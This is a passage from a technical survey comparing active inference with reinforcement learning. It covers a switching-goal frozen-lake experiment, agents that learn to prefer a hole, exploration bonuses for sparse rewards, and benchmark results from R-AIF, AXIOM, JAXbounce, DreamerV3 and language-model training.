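Each agent played 500 episodes, and the researchers repeated this 200 times. In one version the goal stayed on square 6. In the other, the goal and hole swapped places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451.

| Average score | Goal fixed | Goal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
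| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, constant exploration | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, decaying exploration | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

The active inference agent did about as well as any agent could without being told where the goal was. Its first choice of square is a guess, which loses half an episode on average and limits its score with a fixed goal to 99.90. With a moving goal, it also loses one episode at each of the five swaps because it gets no warning of them. That lowers the limit to 98.90, which is the score it got.

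When the goal moved, the three reinforcement learners could not be ranked because their confidence intervals overlap. None did much better than an agent that always went to square 8, which would score 52.

### Why one agent recovers in a single episode

After the first swap, the active inference agent fell into the hole once and went to the other square in the next episode. The reinforcement learners did badly for about 40 episodes. Sajid and colleagues explain that the active inference agent infers that a switch has happened, while the reinforcement learners have to unlearn the old location and learn the new one.

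The Bayesian learner recovers slowly because it treats the goal's location as permanent and adds up all the evidence. Suppose, as a simplification, that it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure at square 6. After 20 real successes, its count is 21 successes to 1 failure, and it estimates a 95% chance of reward there. It then needs 20 falls to bring the estimate down to 50%, and after 100 successes it would need 100. In the experiment, too, recovery took longer with each swap as the counts accumulated.

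The old square loses its value faster under Q-learning, within a few falls, because the learning rate used here moves an estimate halfway to its new target at each update. But the agent then has to find the new goal by chance, and that goal's value spreads back towards the start only one square at a time.

The active inference agent treats the goal's location as part of the current state, which can change. For illustration, suppose its model includes a 1% chance of a swap between episodes and a 0.1% chance of a misleading outcome. Even after finding the frisbee on square 6 many times, the agent starts the next episode only 99% sure that the frisbee is still there. A fall is 999 times as likely if the goal has moved, so one fall reduces that belief to about 9%.

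This is the prediction step of Bayesian filtering, which keeps old evidence from accumulating without limit. If swaps had zero probability in the model, each fall would cancel only one earlier success, as opposing growls cancel in Tiger. The active inference agent would then have the same problem as the Bayesian learner.

Expected free energy (EFE) contributes almost nothing to this result. Squares 6 and 8 are always equally informative, because finding either the goal or the hole reveals where the other is. The two squares therefore have the same epistemic value, and the agent goes to the one more likely to hold the goal.

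The task doesn't need probabilities either. An agent also has an expected score of 98.90 if it follows a rule of going back to the square that gave the reward last time and trying the other one after a fall. The rule and the active inference agent share a built-in assumption that the goal is on one of two squares and may switch between them.

### What a reward maximiser would do with the same model

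Q-learning had no model, but the Bayesian learner shared some of the active inference agent's knowledge. Sajid and colleagues write that the Bayesian learner's model placed the goal on square 6 or 8 and used the same transition probabilities as the active inference agent. Unlike that agent, the Bayesian learner had no explicit context that could switch. It also started with weaker beliefs, with initial counts of 1 compared with 100 in the active inference agent's model.

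The researchers acknowledge much of this. They say their comparison covers only standard, "naive" reinforcement learning, and they suggest giving the Bayesian learner explicit beliefs about hidden contexts. They write that it might then perform about as well as active inference.

Like the active inference agent, a POMDP planner with the same model switches squares in the episode after a fall. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) explains that *contextual MDPs*, in which a hidden context determines how the world behaves, are a special case of POMDPs. Here the POMDP would have 18 states, one for each combination of nine positions and two contexts. If the planner's belief that the goal is on square 6 is p, going there earns 100p on average and going to square 8 earns 100(1 − p), so it goes to whichever square is more likely to have the goal. After a fall, the same Bayesian update gives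 it the same new belief as the active inference agent, which makes the other square more likely.

Reinforcement learning researchers were already working on hidden switches before this comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) describes *hidden-mode MDPs*, in which the world switches between several MDPs and the agent can't observe which one is active. One method, RLCD, keeps a separate model for each mode and uses the one with the smallest prediction error. If no model predicts well, it starts a new one. The agent doesn't need to know the possible goal locations in advance, and it can reuse a model when its mode returns.

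Later methods use neural networks to infer the switch:

- *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) presents an agent that infers when the current context began, so that it can disregard evidence from before the change. It adapted quickly to abrupt changes, including in a grid world where the goal moved, and outperformed earlier methods.
- *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) assumes that the next context depends only on the current one. Its agent still identified the contexts correctly when the experimenters broke this assumption, for example by making the context depend on a cart's position.

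*Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) formalises the same kind of problem, with the agent's environment switching according to a Markov chain.

### Later comparisons

None of the later comparisons discussed here repeats the moving-goal experiment with a reward maximiser that has the same switching model, but some are fairer in other ways.

*Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) compares an active inference planner with POMCP, a reward-maximising planner that simulates possible futures, on two frozen lakes with more than 100 squares. On the easier lake, the active inference planner always reached the frisbee once it had enough planning steps, and POMCP reached it in up to 97% of runs. On the harder lake, only the active inference planner reached the frisbee, but both planners collected almost the same reward because squares near the frisbee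 also gave high rewards. The agents could see their position and the goal never moved, so the experiment compares search methods and does not test how well the agents infer a hidden change.

Millidge compared active inference with two model-free methods on three control tasks, using networks of the same size and the same training settings. Active inference did best at balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm. On a simulated moon landing, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly to increase reward, did much better than the others, and Millidge could not explain why. Matching the networks removes one source of unfairness, but the model-free methods still lacked a model and explicit beliefs.

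*On efficient computation in active inference* compares active inference with Q-learning and Dyna-Q, which adds a learned model to Q-learning, on grids with up to 497 usable squares. In their standard forms, neither Q-learning nor Dyna-Q keeps a belief about a hidden context. Nuijten and colleagues gave all the planners the same model on their own version of Frozen Lake, but the reward-only planner had limited foresight.

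### When preferences copy rewards

In another experiment, Sajid and colleagues changed the rewards and gave the active inference agent matching preferences. They converted a reward of −100 into a preference of −ln 5, or about −1.6 nats. The goal stayed on square 6, and 100 agents of each kind played 100 episodes. They turned off Q-learning's random moves when measuring its score. The table gives the average score, with the average number of moves in brackets.

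| Reward: goal / hole / other squares | Active inference | Bayesian RL | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 99.50 (3.07) | 99.74 (3.00) | 95.32 (3.58) |
| 100 / −100 / 0 | 99.52 (3.03) | 99.77 (3.02) | 95.56 (3.53) |
| 100 / 0 / −10 | 99.47 (3.00) | 99.89 (3.00) | 96.00 (3.48) |
| 100 / −100 / −10 | 99.58 (3.00) | 99.79 (3.01) | 96.47 (3.42) |
| 0 / −100 / 0 | 0.00 (15.00) | 0.00 (15.00) | 0.00 (15.00) |
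| 0 / 0 / 0 | 44.00 (8.67) | 39.94 (9.17) | 0.00 (15.00) |

Whenever the goal had a positive reward, the two belief-based agents behaved almost identically. Sajid and her co-authors conclude that a probabilistic, model-based reinforcement learner can reproduce the active inference agent's behaviour if rewards and preferences correspond. This supports the explanation that the large gap in the moving-goal experiment came from how the agents modelled change.

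The small differences in the first four rows are not evidence that either framework is better. An agent that must guess between the squares in its first episode can expect to score 99.50 over 100 episodes, which is almost exactly what active inference scored. The Bayesian learner scored slightly more, perhaps because it tended to start with square 6, where the goal always was.

When only the hole mattered, all three agents avoided both squares and wandered until time ran out. The active inference agent did so because the expected loss from stepping onto either square was larger than the information gain. The step would reveal the context, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But the square has a 50% chance of being the hole, and one step in the hole is a loss of 1.61 nats, so the expected loss is at least 0.80 nats. The agent therefore never finds out where the hole is.

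### When the reward disappears

With all rewards set to zero, Q-learning never reached the goal. Its value estimates did not change, so with its random moves turned off, it repeated the same loop. Sajid and colleagues report that the two belief-based agents continued to explore.

However, the Bayesian learner's score is weak evidence of purposeful exploration. It reached the goal in 39.94% of episodes and used 9.17 moves on average, almost the same as an agent that chooses at random among the four moves (39.4% and 9.2 moves). Active inference did a little better than chance, reaching the goal in 44.00% of episodes.

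The score is also a poor measure of success for these agents, because an agent that seeks only information learns as much from the hole as from the frisbee. In the main experiment, the preference-free agent ended up on each of the two squares about half the time, and its score of 50.03 is consistent with this. The researchers add that once the agent knows which square is which, it should have no more reason to explore, and its behaviour should become aimless.

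In a separate experiment, the agent had more to learn because it did not know what it would observe on each square. It also had no preferences. It first moved from square 1 to 2, 3 and 6 without revisiting any square, and it took new routes in the next four episodes. This looks like better evidence of deliberate exploration than the scores above, because random movement would often lead the agent back to squares it had just visited.

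### How past outcomes become preferences

Sajid and colleagues also let the agent learn its own preferences. They used a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over probability distributions. It has one positive number for each possible outcome, which works like a count of how often that outcome has occurred. In simplified form, the method is:

1. Give each of the three outcomes (goal, hole and neutral) a starting count of 1.
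2. Divide each count by the total to get the preferences, which are one third each at first.
3. Let the agent play, and add 1 to the count of each outcome it observes.
4. Recalculate the preferences, and use their logarithms as the pragmatic part of EFE.
5. Let the agent choose its next plan. Outcomes it has seen often now score better, so it tends to repeat them and increases the same counts again.

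The agent keeps separate counts for each time step, so it can learn to prefer neutral ice at first and the hole at step four. Suppose it has fallen into the hole by step four in five episodes. Its counts for that step are then 1 for the goal, 6 for the hole and 1 for neutral ice. This gives the hole a preference of 75% and the goal 12.5%, a difference in log preference of ln 6, or about 1.8 nats.

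Steps 1 to 3 estimate how often each outcome occurs, in an ordinary Bayesian way. Step 4 then treats that estimate as what the agent wants, although the counts do not distinguish outcomes the agent sought from those it could not avoid.

The agent starts without preferences and may happen to fall into the hole. It cannot get out, so it observes the same outcome for the rest of the episode, and the counts for all the remaining steps increase. In the next episode, it therefore prefers the hole to the frisbee. If it happens to find the frisbee first, the same process makes it prefer the frisbee. The researchers ran ten simulations of each case.

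In a third experiment, the agent learned both its preferences and what it would observe on each square. At first, novelty made every square worth visiting. After five episodes, the agent was confident enough in its preferences to stop exploring and go straight to the hole. The account is inconsistent, because another passage describes a learned preference for the goal, though either result is consistent with the mechanism.

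### A coherent agent or a failed one?

Sajid and colleagues regard the hole-seeking agent as a success in active inference's own terms, because it has developed a consistent way of behaving. They say the agent has in effect concluded, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They don't recommend this for every purpose, and they accept that a designer who wants the agent to get the frisbee would not want it to have its own motives.

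From the designer's point of view, the agent has failed, and more experience makes the failure worse. The more often the agent sees the hole, the more it prefers the hole, and this preference keeps it from trying anything else.

The first reading is right if the aim is to explain how habits or tastes could form without a reward signal. But consistency is a very weak test of success, because an agent that learned to stay in a corner or walk in circles would pass it.

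It also weakens active inference's usual answer to the dark-room objection. That answer relies on preferences the agent already has, such as avoiding dehydration. The researchers warn that preferences need to be set in advance because the agent may otherwise seek out dark rooms. An agent that learns to prefer whatever happens to it lacks this protection, and the hole in this task is equivalent to a dark room.

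*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) found a similar pattern with learned preferences on FrozenLake. When the map stayed the same, agents gradually kept to a small area and became more confident that they preferred what they kept seeing. When agents learned preferences over rewards instead of hidden states, some came to prefer sub-goal squares over neutral ones. Changing the map more often did not clearly affect these reward preferences, possibly because most squares were neutral.

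Setting preferences by hand avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the preferences chosen. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) tests this on another 3×3 grid, where the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one and only 6 of its 256 plans succeed. Softer preferences worked better than an all-important goal when the agents had preferences only about the goal, but the all-important goal worked better when they also had preferences about the squares along the way.

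## How does each explore when rewards are rare?

On that last grid, 6 of the 256 plans reach the goal, so an agent that picks plans at random finds one after about 43 tries. Longer tasks are much harder to solve by luck. Suppose a corridor has 20 squares and the only reward is at the far end. On each square, one of two buttons moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start. The agent can see which square it is on but doesn't know which buttons are correct.

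An agent that presses buttons at random makes 20 correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration does no better, because its value estimates all stay at zero until it receives a reward. An agent that remembers what each button did and tries the ones it hasn't tested needs at most 21 attempts. Each wrong press ends an attempt but reveals the correct button for that square, and on average 10 of the 20 first guesses are wrong.

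This works only because the agent can see its progress. No method of exploration can help unless the agent can learn something before its first reward. If it had to enter all 20 presses without feedback, and then learned only whether the whole sequence was right, each failure would rule out only one sequence. Even an agent that never repeated a sequence would need about 524,000 attempts on average.

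### Uncertainty about the state and about the model

The corridor agent knows exactly where it is but not what the buttons do, whereas the Tiger agent knows how its world works and is unsure where the tiger is. The epistemic value term of expected free energy (EFE) is zero for every button, because the corridor has no hidden state to infer. The novelty term is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for an untested button, because one press shows which of two equally likely rules is true.

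Most sparse-reward benchmarks resemble the corridor more than Tiger. The agent observes its position well enough but must learn how the world responds to its actions, so novelty matters more than epistemic value.

A Bayesian reward maximiser would not need a bonus in the corridor either. If it believed that a reward lay at the far end, it would test buttons to get there. But such planning is rarely feasible, so designers usually add an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus the agent computes for itself, and train it on the sum r + βr⁺, where r⁺ is the bonus and β its weight.

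### The main exploration methods in reinforcement learning

In the formulas below, the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′.

- **Count bonus:** r⁺ = 1 / √N(s, a), where N is how often the agent has tried that action in that state. The bonus halves when the count quadruples. An agent that sees camera images may never see the same one twice, so it needs an approximate count that treats similar images alike.
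- **Prediction error:** r⁺ = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖², where f is a network that predicts the next state. The bonus is large where the predictions are bad. The *intrinsic curiosity module* (ICM) compares compressed features of the states instead of raw images. It trains these features to reveal which action the agent took, so they tend to leave out changes that the agent did not cause.
- **Random network distillation (RND):** r⁺ = ‖g(s′) − h(s′)‖². The network h has random weights that never change, and g learns to copy its output on the states the agent visits. The copy is poor on unfamiliar states, so the error works like a rough measure of how new a state is.
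- **Information gain:** r⁺ = KL[P(θ | D, s, a, s′) ‖ P(θ | D)], where θ stands for the parameters of the agent's model and D for its past data. The bonus measures how far one transition moves the agent's belief about the model. *Variational information maximizing exploration* (VIME) estimates it with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over each weight.
- **Ensemble disagreement:** r⁺ = the variance of f₁(s, a), …, f_K(s, a), where the K networks learned from the same data but started from different random weights. They agree where they have enough data. Plan2Explore uses this bonus inside a learned world model, so it can plan a route to places where the networks disagree before it has been there.

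Posterior sampling, called Thompson sampling earlier, needs no bonus. The agent draws a model from its belief, acts on it for a whole episode, and then updates the belief. In the corridor, each model contains a guess about every untested button, and the agent follows these guesses until one fails. It therefore also finishes within 21 attempts, provided it expects a reward at the end. An ε-greedy agent instead makes a fresh random choice at each step and rarely gets far from familiar states.

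### How noise traps a curious agent

Suppose a screen beside the start of the corridor shows the result of a new fair coin toss each time the agent looks at it. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. The prediction errors for the corridor's buttons fall to zero as the agent learns them, but the error for the screen never does, so an agent that seeks prediction error can end up watching the screen forever.

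Expected information gain falls with experience. If the agent starts by treating all possible biases of the coin as equally likely, the first toss is expected to yield 0.193 nats. After 100 tosses, the next is expected to yield about 0.005 nats. An untested button is expected to yield 0.693 nats, so the agent goes back to the corridor.

The other methods fall in between. Random network distillation also soon stops giving a bonus for the coin, because the agent has already seen both faces. The agent could still get stuck in front of a screen of random static, where every image is new. The features in ICM help with a screen that changes by itself, but not with one whose channel the agent can switch.

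*Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (Malekzadeh and Plataniotis, 2022) describes two further problems for prediction-error bonuses. If the agent sees only part of the state, two different places can look identical, so a place it has never visited may seem familiar. If states change only slightly between steps, the errors are small even when the states are new. The paper notes that VIME avoids the problems with noise and gradual change, but still depends on partial observations.

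Seeking information gain protects an agent from noise only in principle, because the agent must first learn that the noise is unpredictable. Suppose the screen shows 10,000 independent random pixels and the agent's model has a separate parameter for each one. The first look then has an expected information gain of about 1,930 nats, and the agent needs roughly 7,200 looks before another is expected to yield less information than an untested button. What it learns about the pixels in that time is accurate but useless. Approximating information gain adds further errors. If the agent estimates it from the disagreement among a handful of networks, they can agree by chance or disagree only because training has not finished.

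### How deep active inference estimates novelty

The novelty term in EFE is the information gain that VIME uses, but the agent computes it before acting, by averaging over the outcomes it predicts. *Scaling active inference* (2019) calls the information part of EFE *intrinsic value* and the preference part *extrinsic value*, terms close to reinforcement learning's *intrinsic reward* and *extrinsic reward*.

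Exact novelty requires a belief over every weight in a network, so deep versions approximate it. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, use an ensemble of networks and calculate

novelty ≈ H[average of the networks' predictions] − average of H[each network's prediction]

If half of the networks are certain a button moves the agent forward and half are certain it sends the agent back, the averaged prediction is 50:50. Its entropy is 0.693 nats, while each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so the novelty, which is the difference between the two, is 0.693 nats. For the fair coin, every network predicts 50:50, both entropies are 0.693, and the novelty is zero. Plan2Explore's disagreement bonus measures nearly the same thing using variance instead of entropy. Active inference adds a reason to give the term a weight of 1, though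 the effect of that weight depends on the units of reward, as in Tiger.

A novelty term also helps only if the agent's plans extend far enough to reach something new. If an agent in a corridor plans five steps ahead and has learned every square except the last, all its plans have zero novelty at the start. It has to make 15 correct moves by luck, a chance of one in 32,768, before the last square comes within range. Learning a value function for the novelty bonus removes this problem, because each square's value then includes some of the value of the squares beyond it.

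### Mountain Car

Tschantz and colleagues used the free energy of the expected future, the alternative to EFE that Millidge and his co-authors had proposed, and extended it to model parameters. Their agent observed the true state, so it could gain information only about the model. At each step it optimised a sequence of actions and took only the first.

They tested it on two tasks with sparse rewards and compared it with two other agents. One had the information term removed, and the other sought out transitions its model predicted with high variance. Each result is an average over five runs.

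- **Mountain Car.** The new agent reached the best possible performance in its first episode. On average, neither of the others explored well enough to do well within 25 episodes.
- **Cup Catch.** All three agents did about equally well and levelled off after about 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that random actions reach this goal often enough for directed exploration to add little.

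They also used Half Cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run or flip and receives informative rewards throughout. The agent did much better on this task than soft actor-critic, a leading model-free method, did after 100 episodes. Half Cheetah doesn't require directed exploration, so the agent's learned model is a likelier explanation for the result than its exploration. Practising in a model usually reduces the amount of real experience an agent needs.

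Noel, van Hoof and Millidge (2021), in *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule*, studied Mountain Car more closely, with 30 agents of each type. In this version, every push costs a little and only the goal pays, so an agent that has never reached the goal has a reason to sit still. Their agent has an autoencoder, a recurrent network that predicts future latent states, and the same free-energy objective. It trains for 150 episodes in about three minutes on one processor core. Removing one part of the objective at a time had these effects:

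| Parts of the objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Information and preferences | Reliably learns a near-optimal route |
| Information only | Solves the task |
| Preferences only | Almost never finds the goal |
| Preferences only, after a few episodes with both | Sometimes succeeds, sometimes fails |

This is good evidence that an agent needs some drive to explore on Mountain Car, but the result for the agent that sought only information depends on the task. Noel and colleagues explain that the agent visits the goal at most once per episode, so the goal stays the least familiar place in a very small world. In a world with thousands of unfamiliar places, an agent that sought only information would have no reason to favour the goal. Noel and colleagues also ran no reinforcement learning algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that active inference explores better than an agent with one of the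 bonuses described above.

Adding noise to the observations did no lasting harm, and the model's free energy fell faster with the noise than without it. But the noise was the same everywhere, so there was no especially noisy place where the agent could get stuck.

Noel and colleagues also compared preferences they supplied with preferences the agent learned. When they supplied a bell-shaped preference centred on the goal, agents succeeded when they planned 90 simulation steps ahead but failed when they planned 60. The shortest solution takes about 70 steps. An agent that plans fewer steps than this drives straight towards the goal, because the supplied preference favours getting nearer over backing away. Agents that learned their preferences found the best route while planning far fewer steps ahead.

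The learned preference is a network that estimates how useful each observation is for reaching later rewards. It learns from the Bellman equation with a discount factor, and in reinforcement learning such a network is called a value function. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a survey, describes rewards in active inference, unlike those in reinforcement learning, as sensory states that the agent aims to visit often. The learned preference does not fit that description, because it also gives high scores to positions far from the goal if they lie on the way there. The agent's ability to pursue more distant rewards therefore comes from a standard reinforcement learning method.

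### When the epistemic term discourages exploration

In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built a deep active inference agent one network at a time. The task, based on the dSprites image dataset, is to move a shape up, down, left or right to the correct corner of a picture. Over 500,000 training steps, deep Q-learning collected about 50,000 points and random play lost about 7,000.

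They then trained two versions of their own agent that differed only in whether the last network, the critic, estimated future reward or EFE. The reward version solved the task when it chose the best action, with or without some random moves. The EFE version never solved it. It pressed "down" almost every time, learned to predict the results of "down" very well, and remained uncertain about the other three actions.

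The reason is how Champion and colleagues estimated the epistemic term. The correct term is the expected divergence of the updated belief from the predicted one, and it lowers the EFE. They approximated the updated belief with the encoder's output for one image and averaged over the predicted states alone. This turns the term into a divergence of the predicted belief from the updated one, which raises the EFE.

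The correct formula gives listening a bonus of 0.270 nats for a first growl in Tiger, while the approximation gives it a penalty of 0.337 nats. An agent that minimises the approximation avoids anything that would change its beliefs.

They also tried three variants. Two still penalise learning. The third rewards a fall in uncertainty, as it should, but its free energy became undefined during training. The experiment is therefore not a fair test of curiosity, but it shows that a published derivation of EFE can discourage it when neural networks replace exact beliefs.

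In a later version of the study, Champion and colleagues show in simulation that the epistemic value used in deep active inference can favour losing information. They conclude that the right formula remains an open question. An earlier agent by Fountas and colleagues, which searches a tree of possible futures, did solve dSprites. However, Champion and colleagues question its version of EFE because it relies on two independence assumptions without a proof.

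### Robots that start with an expert's help

*R-AIF* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest results for active inference on robot tasks with sparse rewards. Its agent sees only camera images. In 13 simulated tasks from the Meta-World collection, such as opening a window or pushing an object, the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it succeeds. In two harder tasks from another collection, robosuite, it receives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

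They compared R-AIF with DreamerV3 and adapted versions of two earlier active inference agents. One came from Millidge's work, and the other was van der Himst and Lanillos's CartPole agent with a recurrent memory added. Each agent trained four times on each task, for 1 to 5 million steps. The table shows the success rate over the last 100 episodes.

| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 | Millidge's agent, adapted | CartPole agent, adapted |
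|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-World, average of 13 tasks | 78% | 66% | 28% | 20% |
| robosuite, opening a door | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| robosuite, lifting a block | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On Meta-World, R-AIF and DreamerV3 had the same success rate on seven of the 13 tasks, and DreamerV3 collected slightly more reward on four of those seven. R-AIF's lead came from the other six tasks, especially pushing an object, where its success rate was 60% and DreamerV3's was 10%.

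Nguyen and colleagues gave R-AIF recordings of an expert, with about 22 episodes for Mountain Car, 6 for each Meta-World task and 40 for each robosuite task. The paper does not describe any such help for the other agents. The recordings show a robot how to reach the reward, as a list of the 20 correct buttons would in the corridor. This help should matter most on the two robosuite tasks, where no other agent succeeded.

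The agent turns these recordings into preferences. After each episode, it gives every state a score, positive if the episode succeeded and negative if it failed. Scores are closer to zero for states further from the end. A network learns from these scores to predict the next state of a successful run. The agent receives a bonus for being in a state similar to the predicted one, so it gets feedback at every step instead of only at the goal.

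Novelty-seeking cannot explain R-AIF's results, because R-AIF penalizes novelty. The function that scores imagined futures adds the reward and the similarity bonus, then subtracts the ensemble's estimate of information gain about the model. Nguyen and colleagues subtract it because they want the agent to take actions it is confident about. The agent explores because of two small bonuses, one for varied actions and one for states whose successors are hard to predict. The second bonus can also reward states whose successors are pure noise.

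Separating these causes would require giving DreamerV3 the same recordings and adding R-AIF's learned preferences and its version of EFE one at a time. Until that comparison is made, the most likely explanation for R-AIF's advantage is the expert's recordings and the preferences learned from them.

Malekzadeh and Plataniotis instead train a policy that acts on beliefs. They extend EFE from fixed plans to such policies and prove that their training procedure converges to the best such policy. Their objective sums reward, information gain about the hidden state and a bonus for varied actions. They show that Dreamer is a special case of their method that leaves out the information gain.

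They tested the method on four simulated bodies that have to walk, hop or run, with part of the state hidden or with noise added. They report that it learned faster and finished with higher scores than other methods. They describe the rewards as sparse, but the standard versions of these tasks reward forward movement at every step. The results are therefore better evidence about handling hidden states than about finding rare rewards.

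### AXIOM and the value of a good model

*AXIOM* (2025) introduces an active inference agent that learns simple video games from pixels in 10,000 steps, without neural networks. The agent divides each image into objects, groups the objects into types, and describes their motion with a small set of patterns such as falling or bouncing. It adds a new pattern when no existing one explains what it observes, and regularly merges similar patterns. It chooses between plans by adding the reward it expects from each to the information it expects to gain about its model.

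The researchers compared AXIOM with DreamerV3 and with BBF, a model-free method known for needing little data. They also tested versions of AXIOM with parts removed. The table gives the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging | DreamerV3 | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −87 | −114 | −90 |
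| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | 14 | −1 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −27 | −48 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −45 | −37 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 165 | 35 | 101 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 141 | 60 | 86 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | −21 | −26 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 6 | 4 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 197 | 168 | 122 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −45 | −55 | −96 |

AXIOM beat both of the other methods on six games and tied with the better one on two. On Cross and Drive, its average was the lowest of the three, although the paper describes it as better or equal on every game.

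Removing the information gain term raised AXIOM's average on eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. Without the term, AXIOM beat both DreamerV3 and BBF on nine games. The researchers explain that the term can send the agent to places that are informative but carry penalties. On Bounce, however, it helped the agent find rewards sooner.

Merging patterns mattered far more on Gold and Hunt, where scores fell by about three-quarters without it because the agent could no longer apply what it had learned in one part of the screen to another. AXIOM's advantage therefore comes mainly from its model, whose built-in assumptions about objects suit these games. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered those assumptions.

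AXIOM does not show how well active inference works when rewards are rare. Its designers chose games that people can learn within minutes, so that success would not depend on difficult exploration. They also confirmed that DreamerV3 and BBF improved with more training on the games where the two had done no better than chance after 10,000 steps.

### A benchmark that leaves curiosity out

*JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for active inference agents. The agent moves a bat sideways to catch a falling ball and prefers to observe a collision. In the test's three versions, the ball falls straight down at a known speed, straight down at an unknown speed, or at an angle at an unknown speed. Each version has eight levels of noise.

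Kaul and colleagues ran more than 10,000 simulations with agents that received either the positions or an image. With clean 16×16-pixel images, the image-based agent caught the ball in 93%, 100% and 83% of trials on the three versions of the task. When 5% of the pixels were corrupted, the rates fell to 33%, 33% and 10%. Larger images mostly made performance worse, because errors in the network that reads them accumulated. The agents also need a lot of computation, about 4.5 million predictions per trial with 300 plans of 100 steps.

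The comparison agent follows a fixed rule that moves the bat to its best estimate of where the ball will land. In the harder versions with heavy noise, the active inference agent that received positions caught more balls than the comparison agent, as long as it considered enough plans and looked far enough ahead.

None of this tests exploration. Kaul and colleagues left the information term out of the main experiments because the agent already knows how the ball and bat move. That leaves only an expected score for each plan, so a reward maximiser with the same beliefs and that score as its reward would choose the same plans. They did not run a reinforcement learning agent.

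They turned on the information term in one extra experiment, where hidden friction slowed the bat. The agent's estimate of the friction started at 0.25 and approached the true value of 0.35. It is unclear how much the information term contributed, because any movement of the bat reveals something about friction and they did not repeat the experiment without the term. They also multiplied the preference term by 5 and capped the information term at 1,000, although EFE was supposed to make such choices of scale unnecessary.

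### Reinforcement learning on sparse rewards today

DreamerV3, a reward maximiser with no bonus for information, succeeded at least 70% of the time on nine of the 13 Meta-World tasks in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. A small bonus for varied actions makes it explore, and it learns from its first successes by replaying them and training in its world model.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, used DreamerV3 to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Finding a diamond takes a long chain of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe, but the agent received a reward the first time it reached each of 12 milestones in an episode. The milestones divide one nearly impossible search into 12 manageable ones, just as seeing its progress helps the corridor agent. DreamerV3 never succeeded at the two robosuite tasks, which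 have no milestones.

Language models now learn from equally sparse rewards. A model writes a long solution to a problem and receives 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model mainly on such rewards, with no curiosity bonus, and its accuracy on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The method compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the model more likely to write the better ones. If every attempt fails, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeded as rarely as the random agent in the corridor, that chance would be about one in 65,000. Pretraining on human text gives the model a reasonable chance of success before it receives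 its first reward, much as the expert's recordings did for R-AIF.

Researchers disagree about whether such training can teach a model to solve problems that the pretrained model never could. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones when both had enough attempts. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks in *ProRL*, and it solved some problems that the original had failed at every attempt. Practice on easier problems probably made the harder ones reachable, much as the milestones did in Minecraft.

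## What can each do when nobody supplies a reward function?

The agents that found diamonds and solved mathematics problems received few rewards, but somebody had already decided what would count as success. A reward function can also be missing altogether, for three different reasons:

- **Nobody has chosen a goal yet.** A robot arrives in a house before its owner has decided which chores to give it.
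- **The goal exists but is hard to write down.** The owner wants a tidy kitchen but cannot list everything that makes a kitchen tidy.
- **The agent should form its own goals.** A researcher may want to explain how an animal acquires its tastes.

A method that works in one of these cases may not help in the others, and people who claim that an agent "needs no reward" often don't say which case they mean.

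### What flat preferences lead to

An active inference agent can act without a goal if all n possible observations have the same preference, 1/n. The pragmatic part of expected free energy (EFE) is then ln n for every action, so it cannot affect the choice, and the agent acts only to learn.

In the corridor with 20 squares, novelty leads such an agent to test every button, provided it plans far enough ahead. Once it knows what they all do, all its plans score the same. If it then breaks ties at random, it reaches the far end about once in a million attempts, even though it knows the way. In a world that kept changing, it would always have something new to learn.

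Sajid and colleagues also expected a reinforcement learner to lose its purpose without a reward on their frozen lake. They accept that a reinforcement learner with beliefs could also explore without one, but they think its designer could justify this only by "heuristic arguments", such as the possibility that someone will supply a reward function later. Within a few months, other researchers had formulated that possibility as a precise problem.

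### Exploring before the reward arrives

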